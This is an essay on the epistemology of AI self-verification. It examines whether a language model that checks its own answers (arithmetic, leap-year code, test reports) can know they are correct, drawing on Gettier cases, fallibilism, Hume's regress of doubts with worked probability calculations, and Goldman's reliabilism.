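# Can an AI system know that its own outputs are correct? Self-verification and theories of knowledge

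## What it means for a system to know that its output is correct

In self-verification, an AI system checks its own output. The output may be a number, a sentence or a piece of code, as long as it amounts to a claim that can be true or false. The check may come from the model that gave the answer, a tool it runs, or a proof it supplies. Developers build in these checks to catch errors. Whether a check also gives the system knowledge is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justification. Epistemologists have developed their theories mostly with humans in mind.

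A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next and has been trained further to answer questions. Suppose a user asks one for 23 × 17, and it answers 391. It then recalculates the product as (20 + 3) × (20 − 3), which is 400 − 9, gets 391 again, and reports that its answer is correct. That is true, but it is less obvious what, if anything, the model now knows.

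### Three levels of knowledge

A system that outputs "23 × 17 = 391" might know three things. It might know that 23 × 17 = 391, a proposition about numbers that philosophers would abbreviate as *p*. It might know that its output is correct, which is a fact about a line of text it produced. It might also know that it knows that *p*, which is a fact about itself: that its grasp of the arithmetic is good enough to count as knowledge.

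A system that knows the arithmetic can come to know that its output is correct by a short deduction. Suppose the system knows that *p*, and also knows that its output was the claim that *p*. A claim that *p* is correct exactly when *p*, so the system can infer that its output is correct. Anyone who competently infers a conclusion from things they know ordinarily comes to know the conclusion. (Philosophers call this principle closure. Robert Nozick and some others reject it, and they would want a separate defence of this step.) The deduction also requires the system to know what its output was, and it may not. In a very long session, the original answer may have dropped out of the text the model can process at once. If the model then checks "319", a number it never gave, it has not checked its own output.

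A system can also infer a fact from knowing that its output is correct, and this is usually the inference that matters in self-verification. A pupil who is unsure of her answer, 391, and finds it in the answer key first learns that her answer is correct, and from that she learns what 23 × 17 is. A system that had only guessed could learn the product in the same way from a good check. If it already knew the product, it learns no arithmetic from the check, though the check may add to its evidence or help it to know that it knows.

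Knowing that one knows something is a further step beyond knowing it. A child who can read a clock can learn from a working one that it is 9:12 without having any view about whether the clock works or what knowledge requires. She seems to know the time without knowing that she knows it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) uses logicians' notation for this in an appendix, where K*p* means "the agent knows that *p*". Under Axiom T, K*p* → *p*, whatever an agent knows is true. Under Axiom 4, K*p* → KK*p*, an agent who knows something also knows that they know it. Axiom T is widely accepted. Axiom 4, which logicians call positive introspection and philosophers discuss as the KK principle, is much disputed. It implies that if the child knows the time, she also knows that she knows it.

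*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces an exchange from October 2024 that shows how easy it is to confuse whether an answer is correct with whether the model was in a position to know it. A commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm. When the user asked whether it was sure and pointed out that it had no real-time access, the model apologised and withdrew the answer. The correction concerned whether the model could have known the time and did not address whether 3:47 pm was right. Because the user supplied the reason for the correction, the exchange is poor evidence that the model could have found the fault unaided.

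### Five kinds of self-check

No check makes a wrong answer right. Checks differ in what would have to go wrong for a wrong answer to get through.

Grading takes the least computation. The model receives its own question and answer as a fresh input and returns a verdict, or a probability that the answer is right. But the same model with the same training does the checking, so whatever led it to write 381 may also lead it to approve 381. How often such verdicts are accurate has to be measured. It is also unclear what a stated confidence measures. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that the random element in text generation confounds any confidence a model states when prompted.

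In resampling, the system answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counts how often the answers agree. If ten runs out of ten give 391, the answer was not a chance result of one run. But a mistake that the model makes every time will also score ten out of ten. Keeling and Street object that the degree of agreement depends on settings the user controls, such as the temperature, which governs the amount of randomness. At a low enough temperature, the runs agree whatever the question. Reading the model's confidence directly from the probabilities it assigns to words does not help much either, because those probabilities attach to strings rather than propositions. Whatever confidence the model has in a single proposition is divided among "391", "the answer is 391" and "three hundred and ninety-one".

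Solving a problem again by a different method is a stronger check than agreement alone. For 391 to be wrong after the check by squares, the original multiplication and the calculation 400 − 9 would both have to contain errors that led to the same number. That is unlikely if the two methods are independent, but both rely on the same reading of the question. If the user had typed 23 × 71 and the model had misread it as 23 × 17, both methods would give the correct answer to the wrong question.

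Running a test gives the model evidence from outside itself. This helps a lot with a single multiplication, because one line of code computes the whole answer. Programs are harder to check. Suppose a user asks for a function that identifies leap years, and the model writes one that returns "true" for every year divisible by 4. The function passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The model chose only three years to test, and a model that has the rule wrong will tend to write tests with the same mistake.

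A proof can show that a leap-year function is correct for every year at once. The system supplies a certificate, an extra piece of output that a small, simple program can check step by step. The verdict then depends on the checking program, the hardware and the formal statement of the problem, rather than on the model's opinion of its own work. If that statement wrongly defines a leap year as any year divisible by four, a function with the same error can still have a valid proof.

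### Justified true belief and the stopped clock

Whether any of these checks yields knowledge depends on what knowledge is. The usual starting point is that a person knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, the person believes that *p*, and the person is justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls the idea that philosophers held this view for most of their history "something of a convenient fiction", since the view's twentieth-century critics were the first to state it in this form. The best known of these critics is Edmund Gettier. His *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) used the three conditions as a template for several then-recent proposals and argued in under three pages that a belief could meet all three conditions without being knowledge.

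The running example fits this analysis fairly well. The facts of arithmetic determine whether the model's arithmetic answer is true, and a self-check might provide justification. If it had really been 3:47 in Tokyo, the model's answer about the time would have been true but still a guess, because the model had no evidence for it.

The difficult cases are those in which a belief is well justified but true only by luck. Bertrand Russell described one in 1948, fifteen years before Gettier. In the version retold in *Knowing What Knowing Is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018), a man looks at a clock and comes to believe correctly that it is 9:12. But the clock has stopped, and he happened to look at it when its hands showed the right time. He has the ordinary justification for his belief, since people tell the time by clocks without first testing them, yet few would say that he knows what time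 it is. OpenStax's *Knowledge* credits the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti with an older case, in which a traveller sees a mirage and concludes that there is water in the valley, and there is in fact water hidden underground.

A self-check can be right by accident, like a stopped clock that happens to show the correct time. For example, a model might write a correct leap-year function and run its tests, but the testing program crashes without a message, and the "all tests passed" report that the model reads is left over from yesterday's tests of another function. The leap-year function is correct, and a clean test report is as good a reason to believe this as programmers usually have. But the report has no connection to this function and would have been the same if the function had been wrong.

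So a system can pass a respectable check and be right without knowing that its output is correct. The pass must also be connected to the correctness of the answer on that occasion, and epistemologists have proposed many accounts of this connection since 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* finds no consensus that any of them fully defines knowledge. There is therefore no agreed definition to apply to a machine, but the cases still rule out some accounts, including any on which the stale report gives knowledge.

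### Whether a machine can be a knower

All of this assumes that a machine can meet the same conditions for knowledge as a person, and belief is the condition most in doubt. Millière and Buckner's survey describes sharply opposed views on whether language models have beliefs. Some hold that ascribing beliefs to a language model is a category error born of anthropomorphism, while milder sceptics treat the ascription as a useful fiction. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that these systems do have beliefs. People reliably and literally describe them as answering questions, and on Cappelen and Dever's view nothing can answer a question without a network of beliefs and intentions, so evidence that the systems answer questions is also evidence that they have beliefs. David Chalmers would instead look for "generalized" attitudes, which share the structure of belief without everything that accompanies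 it in humans.

Goldstein and Levinstein say in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that belief requires both inner states that represent the world and dispositions to act on them. They think the evidence for representation is strong. One of their examples is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers fitted simple classifiers, known as probes, to its internal activity and used them to identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered that activity to "flip" a square, the network's next moves changed to suit the altered board. The network therefore uses the information as well as carrying it. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have dispositions to act, because that depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as the pursuit of goals.

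Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a belief-like state inside a model should track the truth, be consistent, be detectable by the same method across different subjects, and guide the model's output. In related experiments, they trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes did worse than chance because they had picked up some surface feature that tends to accompany truth. By the same standard, a model that answers 391 to 23 × 17 and then prints "correct" has not yet shown that it believes anything. We would want to find an internal state that favours "23 × 17 = 391", disfavours "23 × 17 is not 391", and affects the verdict. The failure of particular probes does not show that no such state exists.

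Another approach is to start with definitions of knowledge and examine what each requires. Fierro and colleagues do this for five definitions from the philosophical literature. The most permissive defines knowledge as true belief, but requires the belief to cohere with what follows from it, so a model that knows 17 times 23 is 391 should also accept that 391 divided by 17 is 23. The second defines knowledge as justified true belief. The third follows Timothy Williamson in treating knowledge as a basic mental state that isn't built up from belief. The fourth, a virtue account, holds that knowledge comes from exercising intellectual virtues, and the fifth, a pragmatic account, holds that it shows in what its possessor can do with it. A self-check serves a different purpose under each definition. For example, it can supply missing justification under the second, but the first doesn't require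 any.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed philosophers and computer scientists (100 according to the abstract, 105 according to the description of the survey) to compare which definitions of knowledge the two groups prefer and whether they think language models can really be said to know. A survey of that size is useful for showing whether the two fields use the word "know" differently, but it cannot establish whether the word applies to a model that has just checked its arithmetic.

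Ernest Sosa's version of the virtue account builds self-checking into knowledge. He treats a belief as a kind of attempt, like a shot at a target. The attempt is accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it draws on competence, and apt if it succeeds because of that competence. The man at the stopped clock reads clocks well, but his belief is not apt because that skill is not why he was right. Sosa distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which is apt belief, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires an apt judgement about one's own belief.

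Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, applies this distinction to a self-driving car. The car gets home because it drives competently, so it has animal knowledge. In his view, it cannot reflect on whether it ought to be driving in these conditions, because it has nothing to compare its skill with and will set off whenever a passenger tells it to. He concludes that machines lack reflective knowledge and that what they are missing seems to be consciousness, though he allows that such reflection may be better called wisdom. The example is now dated, because a system that re-solves a problem, compares the results and declines to answer when they conflict does much of what the car could not. Anneborg could still object that such a comparison is not reflection unless it is conscious, but he offers little argument for that claim.

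DeVilling proposes to avoid this dispute by assessing outputs as claims to knowledge without ascribing any mental state to the system. On this deflationary approach, "Your package arrives Tuesday" is an unjustified assertion if the model has no tracking data, whatever is happening inside it. DeVilling also claims that language models have no beliefs, but the method doesn't require this, and Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence casts some doubt on it. The method works best when there is an obvious record to consult, such as tracking data. An answer to 23 × 17 has no such record behind it, so its justification has to come from the process that produced and checked it.

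How much of the original question still applies depends on which of these positions one takes. If models have beliefs, even thin ones, the question applies in full, at all three levels. If they have none, the literal answer is no under any definition of knowledge that requires belief, and the more interesting question is whether the user knows. A person who reads a good thermometer knows the temperature even though the thermometer knows nothing, and one can ask whether a person who reads "391, checked" knows the product in the same way. Under the deflationary approach, one can still ask whether a passed check warrants the claim that the output is correct, and whether the system's reports about its own reliability have any warrant of their own. Knowing that one knows has no obvious place in this approach, because it no longer assumes a knower.

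## Does the possibility of error rule out knowledge?

Any of the five self-checks can pass a wrong answer. From this alone, a sceptic might argue that no check ever gives a system knowledge, whichever account of knowledge is right:

1. Any belief could be false.
2. A belief that could be false is not knowledge.
3. So no system knows that any of its outputs is correct.

The conclusion follows only if "could be false" means the same in both premises. The phrase has at least three meanings, and none of them makes both premises obviously true.

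### What "could be false" might mean

"Could be false" sometimes means "is not a necessary truth". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* gives the example that at least a thousand kangaroos are alive in Australia. This is true, but it need not have been, and philosophers call such truths contingent. In this sense of the phrase, the first premise is wrong about arithmetic, because 23 × 17 would have been 391 however history had gone. The second premise is wrong too, because an ecologist who has counted kangaroos from the air knows that there are more than a thousand, even though a drought could have killed them but didn't.

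The second premise can still seem right, because people say that if you know something, it can't be false. That saying is ambiguous. With □ for "necessarily" and K*p* for "someone knows that *p*", it could mean either of these:

- □(K*p* → *p*): necessarily, if someone knows that *p*, then *p* is true.
- K*p* → □*p*: if someone knows that *p*, then *p* is a necessary truth.

The upper formula is Axiom T extended to every possible situation, and hardly anyone disputes it. The lower formula would limit knowledge to things like arithmetic, so nobody could know, for example, what time it is.

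The lower formula does not follow from the upper one. Suppose there are only two ways the world might be. In one, kangaroos are plentiful and the ecologist knows that there are more than a thousand. In the other, a drought has left only fifty, so nobody knows that there are more than a thousand. Nobody knows a falsehood in either case, so the upper formula holds. But the lower formula fails in the first case, because what the ecologist knows there is false in the second and so is not a necessary truth. Logicians call the step from the upper formula to the lower one a scope fallacy, because it narrows the scope of "necessarily" from the whole conditional to its last part. Inferring "this bachelor could never have married" from "necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried" is the same mistake.

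A more careful sceptic will talk about the support for a belief rather than the fact itself. On this second meaning, a belief could be false if its grounds do not guarantee its truth. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the word "fallibilism" in the nineteenth century, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for the thesis that all beliefs are, at best, fallibly justified. Most epistemologists accept this thesis and still think that people know a great deal. They hold that one can know something on grounds that do not exclude every possibility of error, which is the sense of fallibilism that matters for the sceptic's argument. Infallibilists hold that knowledge requires grounds that exclude every such possibility.

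Arithmetic is also a problem for this definition. Suppose that grounds are fallible when someone could have them and still be wrong. Nobody could be wrong in believing that 23 × 17 = 391, whatever their grounds, because the product could not be anything else. A model that picked 391 at random would then have infallible grounds, which is absurd. The encyclopedia's solution is to look at the general way in which someone formed the belief. A belief is fallibly justified if it comes from a way of thinking that can lead to false beliefs, even if this particular belief could not be false. For example, someone may believe that 2 + 2 = 4 only because an unreliable teacher said so. A mathematician may have worked through a proof of it, but people sometimes make mistakes in proofs. Similarly, a model that gets 23 × 17 right may use a procedure that gives the wrong product for 23 × 19.

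This also explains why a system cannot escape fallibility by producing evidence that logically entails its answer. In the encyclopedia's example, someone believes that he is a living, breathing Superman and infers that he is alive. The inference is valid, but he has no good reason to accept the premise. Likewise, the verdict "I have confirmed that 391 is correct" entails that 391 is correct, but it is only as good as the process that produced it.

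Fallibility does not depend on whether anyone feels doubt. A person can feel no doubt when the evidence is poor, or hesitate out of stubbornness when it is excellent. Likewise, a model's immediate apology when a user asks "Are you sure?" does not show that it has detected a weakness in the grounds for its answer, nor does a report of 100% confidence show that those grounds are perfect.

If "could be false" means that a belief came from a fallible method, the first premise is nearly true. But the second premise is then infallibilism, which needs an argument that Axiom T cannot supply. The axiom rules out knowing falsehoods, but not knowing truths by methods that sometimes fail. Reading a clock sometimes fails, as in the stopped-clock case, yet people who read working clocks still seem to know the time.

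In everyday speech, "could be false" has a third meaning. Someone who says "the answer might be 381" usually means that, for all they know, it is 381. On this reading, the second premise is true by definition, because you don't know that a belief is true if, for all you know, it is false. But the first premise then means that nobody knows whether any of their beliefs is true, which is what the sceptic was supposed to prove.

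### Beliefs that are true whenever someone holds them

The first premise is about *any* belief, and it has exceptions even if we are thinking about methods. Descartes' example was "I am thinking". Nobody can think this falsely, because thinking it is itself thinking. Tyler Burge extended the idea to judgements such as "I think, with this very thought, that writing requires concentration". Whoever makes this judgement thereby thinks that writing requires concentration, so the judgement makes itself true. Burge calls these judgements self-verifying, but they don't involve self-verification in the sense of a system checking its output.

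The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* explains the guarantee by comparing thought with writing. Nobody can write down "I am thinking that water is wet" without also writing down "water is wet". Likewise, nobody can judge that they are thinking that water is wet without thinking that water is wet. Their judgment is only contingently true, since they might have been thinking about something else, but beliefs formed this way are never false.

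It is less clear whether such a judgement is also knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from a "slow switching" thought experiment. A traveller moves, without noticing, to a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. After some years, her word "water" comes to stand for the new liquid. When she judges that she is thinking that water is wet, she is right, but some philosophers deny that she understands her own thought well enough to know what she is thinking. Others doubt more generally that a judgement counts as knowledge just because it cannot be false.

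A simple program supports the second doubt. "This output contains five words" is true whenever it is the whole output. A program that can print only this sentence will always be right, but it hasn't counted anything, and few people would say that it knows how many words it has printed. "I am thinking" isn't even guaranteed to be true when a machine prints it. A tape recorder can play those words, but this doesn't show that it thinks, because the guarantee comes from the act of thinking.

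The first premise is therefore false as stated, but the sceptic can repair it by replacing "any belief" with "almost any belief". The revised premise would still cover the products of two-digit numbers, the correctness of leap-year functions and nearly everything else that users ask about.

### "I know it, but it might be false"

Infallibilists defend the second premise by appealing to how people talk. Suppose a model outputs, "I know that this function is correct, but it might be wrong." The second half seems to take back the first. Philosophers call such sentences concessive knowledge attributions. Dougherty and Rysiew, in *Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, apply the term to any utterance that credits someone with knowing one thing and grants that something incompatible with it is possible. Vollet (2023) notes in *Fallibilism and the Certainty Norm of Assertion* that fallibilists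 must grant that these sentences can be true, even though they sound incoherent.

In the 1970s, Peter Unger argued from similar observations that people know almost nothing. He compared "certain" with "flat". Strictly speaking, he argued, a surface is flat only if nothing could be flatter, so a table with microscopic bumps is not flat, even if we call it flat for convenience. In the same way, a person is certain of something only if nobody could be more certain of anything. Unger held that knowledge requires this absolute certainty, which is the weak point of his argument. A pupil who has just multiplied 23 by 17 may be more certain that she exists than that the product is 391, but she still seems to know the product.

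David Lewis wanted to keep the infallibilist intuition without the scepticism. On his 1996 account, someone knows that *p* if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which *p* is false, except those that the people discussing that person's knowledge are properly ignoring. The word "every" keeps the account infallibilist, but what it covers changes with the conversation, just as someone in a bar who says that every glass is empty is talking only about the glasses in that bar.

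Suppose a programmer says a model knows, because the tests passed, that its leap-year function works. She is ignoring the possibility that the test report is left over from yesterday. If a colleague mentions it, they are no longer ignoring it, and on Lewis's view the same sentence is false in their conversation until someone rules the possibility out. Lewis also held that nobody can properly ignore a possibility that is actual. If the report really is yesterday's, the model never knew the function worked, even if nobody mentions the possibility. In a philosophy seminar about far-fetched errors, a sceptic may therefore be right to say that no system knows its outputs are correct, but it doesn't follow that the programmer said anything false at work.

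On Lewis's definition, everyone automatically knows every arithmetical truth, because there is no possibility to eliminate in which, for example, 23 × 17 is not 391. Lewis accepted this odd result, but added that people may fail to recognise a necessary truth when a complicated sentence expresses it. For a system that checks its multiplication, the useful question on this account is whether it has eliminated the possibilities in which its line of text is not the right answer to the user's question. Those possibilities are real, and a second calculation can eliminate some of them.

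Other philosophers try to explain the odd sentences without giving up fallibilism. Patrick Rysiew argued in 2001 that the sentences sound odd because of their implicatures, Paul Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond what the words mean. Saying "Some of the tests passed" suggests that some failed, though the sentence would still be true if they had all passed. Similarly, someone who mentions a possibility of error suggests that it deserves attention. This suggestion conflicts with a claim to know, so the sentence sounds wrong even when both halves are true.

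Stanley (2005), in *Fallibilism And Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, answers Lewis differently. Lewis had written that to speak of fallible knowledge "just sounds contradictory". Stanley agrees that most concessive sentences are false, but denies that fallibilists are committed to them. On his view, "it might be wrong" means roughly that nothing the speaker knows rules out its being wrong. A speaker who knows that a function is correct knows something that rules this out, so the concession is false. Fallibilism is the claim that a person can know something without having evidence that entails it, so a fallibilist can still reject the concessive sentence.

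Philosophers still disagree about these replies. Littlejohn, in *Concessive Knowledge Attributions and Fallibilism* (2011), criticises both Stanley's response and Trent Dougherty and Rysiew's defence of the implicature account. Davis, in *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023), argues that the sentences are contradictory in meaning in every context, which counts against both Rysiew and Lewis. He holds that this still allows a person to know something on a basis that does not entail it, but rules out their knowing anything that is not certain for them.

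Stanley, Davis and Rysiew all leave room for knowledge from an imperfect check. There is also a simpler reason to think that the odd sentences do not support the sceptic. "I know that 23 × 17 is 391, although I sometimes get multiplications wrong" sounds ordinary. It admits that the method is fallible, and the repaired first premise is true of arithmetic only if it claims no more than that. The sentence sounds odd only if the speaker says instead that this answer might be wrong.

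### People and outside checkers are fallible too

If the second premise were true, people would have no knowledge either. David Hume saw this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The rules of mathematics are certain, he wrote in the chapter *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, but the people who apply them make mistakes, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Hume observed that even expert mathematicians do not fully trust a result when they first discover it. Their confidence grows each time they go over the proof, grows more when their friends approve it, and is greatest when the learned world accepts it. Merchants, too, do not rely only on their accountants' skill, but set out their accounts in a way that helps to expose errors.

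Hume's friends and merchants correspond to a second model that reviews an answer, a human who marks it, or a program that checks a proof. Each reduces the risk of error without removing it. The reviewing model can share the first model's blind spots, people overlook evidence and misremember, and a proof checker can have a bug. If fallible methods never give knowledge, these outside checks don't give it either, so the sceptic's argument is not an objection to *self*-checking in particular. An outside check may well be better, but that would have to be because it catches more errors, or different ones, and these differences don't matter under infallibilism.

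Hume thought it too easy to dismiss the sceptic on the ground that her own premises could be false and so, by her own standard, she does not know them. The sceptic uses reason to argue against reason, so her argument weakens itself as it weakens reason. But Hume pointed out that the argument would have to destroy all conviction before it lost all its own force, so this reply does not help anyone who wants to keep some beliefs.

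### Hume's regress of checks

Hume then made a more ambitious argument that does not assume infallibilism. It starts from the sensible advice to take one's own record into account. Suppose a model answers 391 and a check marks the answer correct. The check is sometimes wrong, so the model should be a little less confident. But its estimate of the check's error rate could also be wrong, so it must correct for that too, and this correction is also open to doubt. Hume claimed that each new doubt must weaken the original belief, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability". If so, a system that kept checking its checks would lose every belief it started with.

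Hume didn't conclude that people should give up their beliefs. He said nobody can, because nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe. Once the mind has made a judgement and reviewed it, further review is a strain and the doubts it raises have less force. He took this to show that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning. A computer program might not escape the doubts this way, since it can repeat the same review a thousand times without strain. So whether the reasoning itself is sound matters more for machines.

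On a natural reading of the argument, we multiply the probabilities. If each level of checking is 99% reliable, the belief's probability is 0.99 after one level and 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 after two. It falls below one half after 69 levels and approaches zero as the levels continue. *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2020) attributes this reading of Hume to C. S. Peirce, W. V. Quine and Richard Popkin. Its title is David Stove's verdict on the argument.

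The multiplication leaves something out: an answer can be right even when the check on it is faulty. A broken grader does not change the product of 23 and 17. Let *A* be the claim that the answer is correct and *B* the claim that the check on it is sound. The law of total probability says that

P(*A*) = P(*A*|*B*) × P(*B*) + P(*A*|not-*B*) × P(not-*B*).

P(*A*|*B*) is the probability that the answer is correct if the check is sound, and P(*A*|not-*B*) is the probability that it is correct if the check is faulty. Multiplying the reliabilities keeps only the first term. If we assume for simplicity that each level depends only on the one above it, the long product is the probability that the answer is correct and every check in the chain is sound. That probability tends to zero, but it is not the probability that the answer is correct.

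Suppose each level has a 0.99 chance of being right if the next level is right, and a 0.5 chance if it is not. If the next level has probability *x* of being right, this one has probability 0.99*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), or 0.5 + 0.49*x*. If we treat the first check as certainly sound, the answer has a 0.99 probability of being right. If we doubt that check but treat the check on it as certainly sound, the probability falls to 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.9851. The table continues this process, and its last column assumes instead that the highest check is certainly faulty.

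| Levels of checking | Simple product | Answer's probability if the highest check is sound | Answer's probability if the highest check is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.983 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.981 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

The probability settles at 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98, where one more round of doubt makes no difference because 0.5 + 0.49*x* equals *x*. The last two columns converge because a change at one level changes the level below it by only 49% as much. After ten levels, switching the highest check from certainly sound to certainly faulty changes the answer by less than 0.001.

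Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, prove the general result. Let α be the chance that a level is right if the next one holds and β the chance that it is right if the next one does not, with the same values throughout. Repeated substitution gives a series:

β + β(α − β) + β(α − β)² + β(α − β)³ + …

As long as α − β is between 0 and 1, the series adds up to β/(1 − α + β). They illustrate this with bacteria. Suppose a bacterium has a 0.99 chance of having some trait if its mother had it and a 0.02 chance if she did not. The formula gives 0.02/0.03, so a bacterium with an endless line of ancestors has a two-thirds chance of having the trait. The calculation requires no information about a first ancestor. Further doubts can even raise a probability. In an example from Peijnenburg and Atkinson's 2020 paper, where α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, the probability of a belief starts at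 0.5 and rises towards 0.6.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis (no relation to David) made the same mistake as Hume's interpreters. He argued from 1929 onwards that nothing can be probable unless something is certain, since a chain of mere probabilities would shrink to zero. Bertrand Russell argued much the same in 1948. Hans Reichenbach pointed out the missing term to Russell in a letter the next year, and Russell admitted the error. C. I. Lewis was not persuaded and asked for a proof that such a chain could settle above zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without giving one, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg present their result as the answer to that challenge.

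### When repeated doubt does destroy a belief

Under the formula, Hume would be right if β were 0 at every level and α were fixed below 1, at 0.99 for example. Only the simple product would remain, and the probability would fall to zero. For a self-check, this would mean that an answer is always wrong when the check on it is faulty, and that each check is always faulty when the check on it is faulty. But an answer can still be right when the grader that checked it has a bug, even though such a grader may also approve wrong answers.

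Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that nearly all chains still settle on a definite value when α and β vary from level to level, and that this value is above zero as long as β is above zero somewhere. The exceptions are chains in which α approaches 1 and β approaches 0 so fast that each level nearly guarantees the one below it, and its failure nearly guarantees failure below. The highest level's probability then keeps affecting the answer's probability, however long the chain gets. In one of their examples, the answer's probability approaches ⅜ plus half the probability of the highest level as the chain gets longer. An endless chain of this kind has no highest level, so the answer's probability remains undetermined.

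Hume's claim that repeated doubt reduces a belief's probability to "nothing" also depends on what he meant by "nothing". David Owen has objected that if the probability fell to zero, the sceptic would be certain that the belief was false, and Hume's sceptic is not certain of anything. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, suggests that Hume used a different scale. Hume seems to measure the strength of evidence by subtracting the number of unfavourable cases from the number of favourable ones and dividing by the total. Evenly balanced evidence then scores 0, where we would say 0.5. On this scale, the question is whether repeated doubt drives a belief down to a modern probability of one half.

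Sometimes it does. With α = 0.99 and β = 0.01, the formula gives 0.01/0.02, or one half, as it does whenever α and β add up to 1. This is a more serious possibility than a fall to zero, because β only has to be as small as the chance of error when the next level holds, not zero. It can happen if a faulty check is nearly always accompanied by a wrong answer. A model that usually multiplies two-digit numbers correctly doesn't meet this condition, since its answer will probably be right whether or not the grader works. A model that guesses a long password and relies on a check to confirm success comes much closer, because if the check is faulty, an approved guess is almost certainly wrong. An endless series of doubts need not reduce the probability of a belief to zero, but the probability that remains depends on β.

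Millican's more basic objection is that reason never requires us to continue the series. He imagines solving a quadratic equation when a mistake would cost $1,000. If he has been right 95% of the time, insurance against a mistake is worth up to $50 to him, so estimating his own reliability is useful. Estimating the reliability of that estimate is useful only if he has new information, such as a record of how well he has judged his reliability before. It is hard to think of a realistic reason to go beyond that. If a system repeatedly assesses the reliability of its last verdict, it learns nothing from the later rounds unless they draw on new evidence.

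*Infinite epistemic regress and internalism* (2014) objects that Peijnenburg and Atkinson do not share all the assumptions behind the traditional regress of justification, and that their mathematics therefore fails to address it. The calculation does take α and β as given, so a sceptic can still ask what justifies the figure of 0.99 and, if someone measured it, how reliable the measurement was.

### Having a justification and showing that one has it

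That question belongs to a regress that doesn't depend on probabilities. The sceptic says that before a system relies on a check, it must show that the check is reliable, then show that whatever it used for this is reliable, and so on. Atkinson and Peijnenburg recount that the ancient Greek sceptic Agrippa allowed only three outcomes: the reasons go on for ever, they stop at one that has no support, or they go round in a circle. A model's reasoning is circular if it cites the number of answers its checks have passed as evidence that the checks are reliable.

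William Alston challenged this demand in a 1980 paper on what he called "level confusions". He distinguished being justified in a belief from being justified in believing that one is justified. He also distinguished being justified from the activity of justifying, which means defending a belief by giving reasons for it. The child who reads a working clock is justified in her belief about the time, even though she has never defended a belief this way and might do badly if she tried. The sceptic's regress begins only if nobody can be justified in a belief without first defending it successfully. Alston saw no reason to accept this condition, and thought it seemed plausible mainly because philosophers had confused the two levels.

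If Alston is right, a model whose check is good enough can know that 391 is correct without having shown that the check is good enough. It may not know that it knows this, but that is a problem only for those who accept the KK principle. A sceptic may object that this conclusion holds only if the check is good enough. That is true, but whether it is good enough depends on how the check works and how often it fails. A system can meet this condition without being able to prove that it does, just as a clock can keep good time without anyone having tested it.

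Under Alston's distinction, some people still need evidence about a check. A hospital deciding whether to let a model calculate drug doses needs its own justification for trusting the model, even though the model's beliefs might already be justified. To get that justification, someone has to find out how often the check passes a wrong dose.

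## Reliabilism: how good the checking process has to be

Alston's distinction allows a system to have a justification that it cannot show, but it does not settle what makes a check good enough to provide one. Reliabilists think this depends on how often the process gets things right. On their view, if a model calculates drug doses by a process that mostly gives correct answers, its beliefs about doses are justified, even if no one has measured how accurate the process is.

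### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, started from bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation. He argued that they share a tendency to produce errors, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. So he proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. This applies even to beliefs that could not be false. In one of his examples, Nelson reaches a complex mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning, so his belief is unjustified.

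A reliable process need not be perfect. Goldman set no exact minimum, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague on this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), which he wrote with Bob Beddor, the share of the process's beliefs that are true can be below 100% but presumably has to be well above 50%. A justified belief can therefore be false. If a model nearly always reads questions correctly but misreads 23 × 71 as 23 × 17, it may justifiably believe that 391 is the answer the user wanted. A justified belief can also be true by luck. Reading test reports is a reliable process, so the model that read yesterday's report by mistake had a justified, true belief about its leap-year function. Reliabilists need a further condition to explain why that belief wasn't knowledge.

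Good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions, so Goldman requires only that inference be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true conclusions when its premises are true. For the conclusion to be justified, the premises must be justified too. They may rest on other beliefs, but the chain ends in processes, such as perception, that do not start from beliefs.

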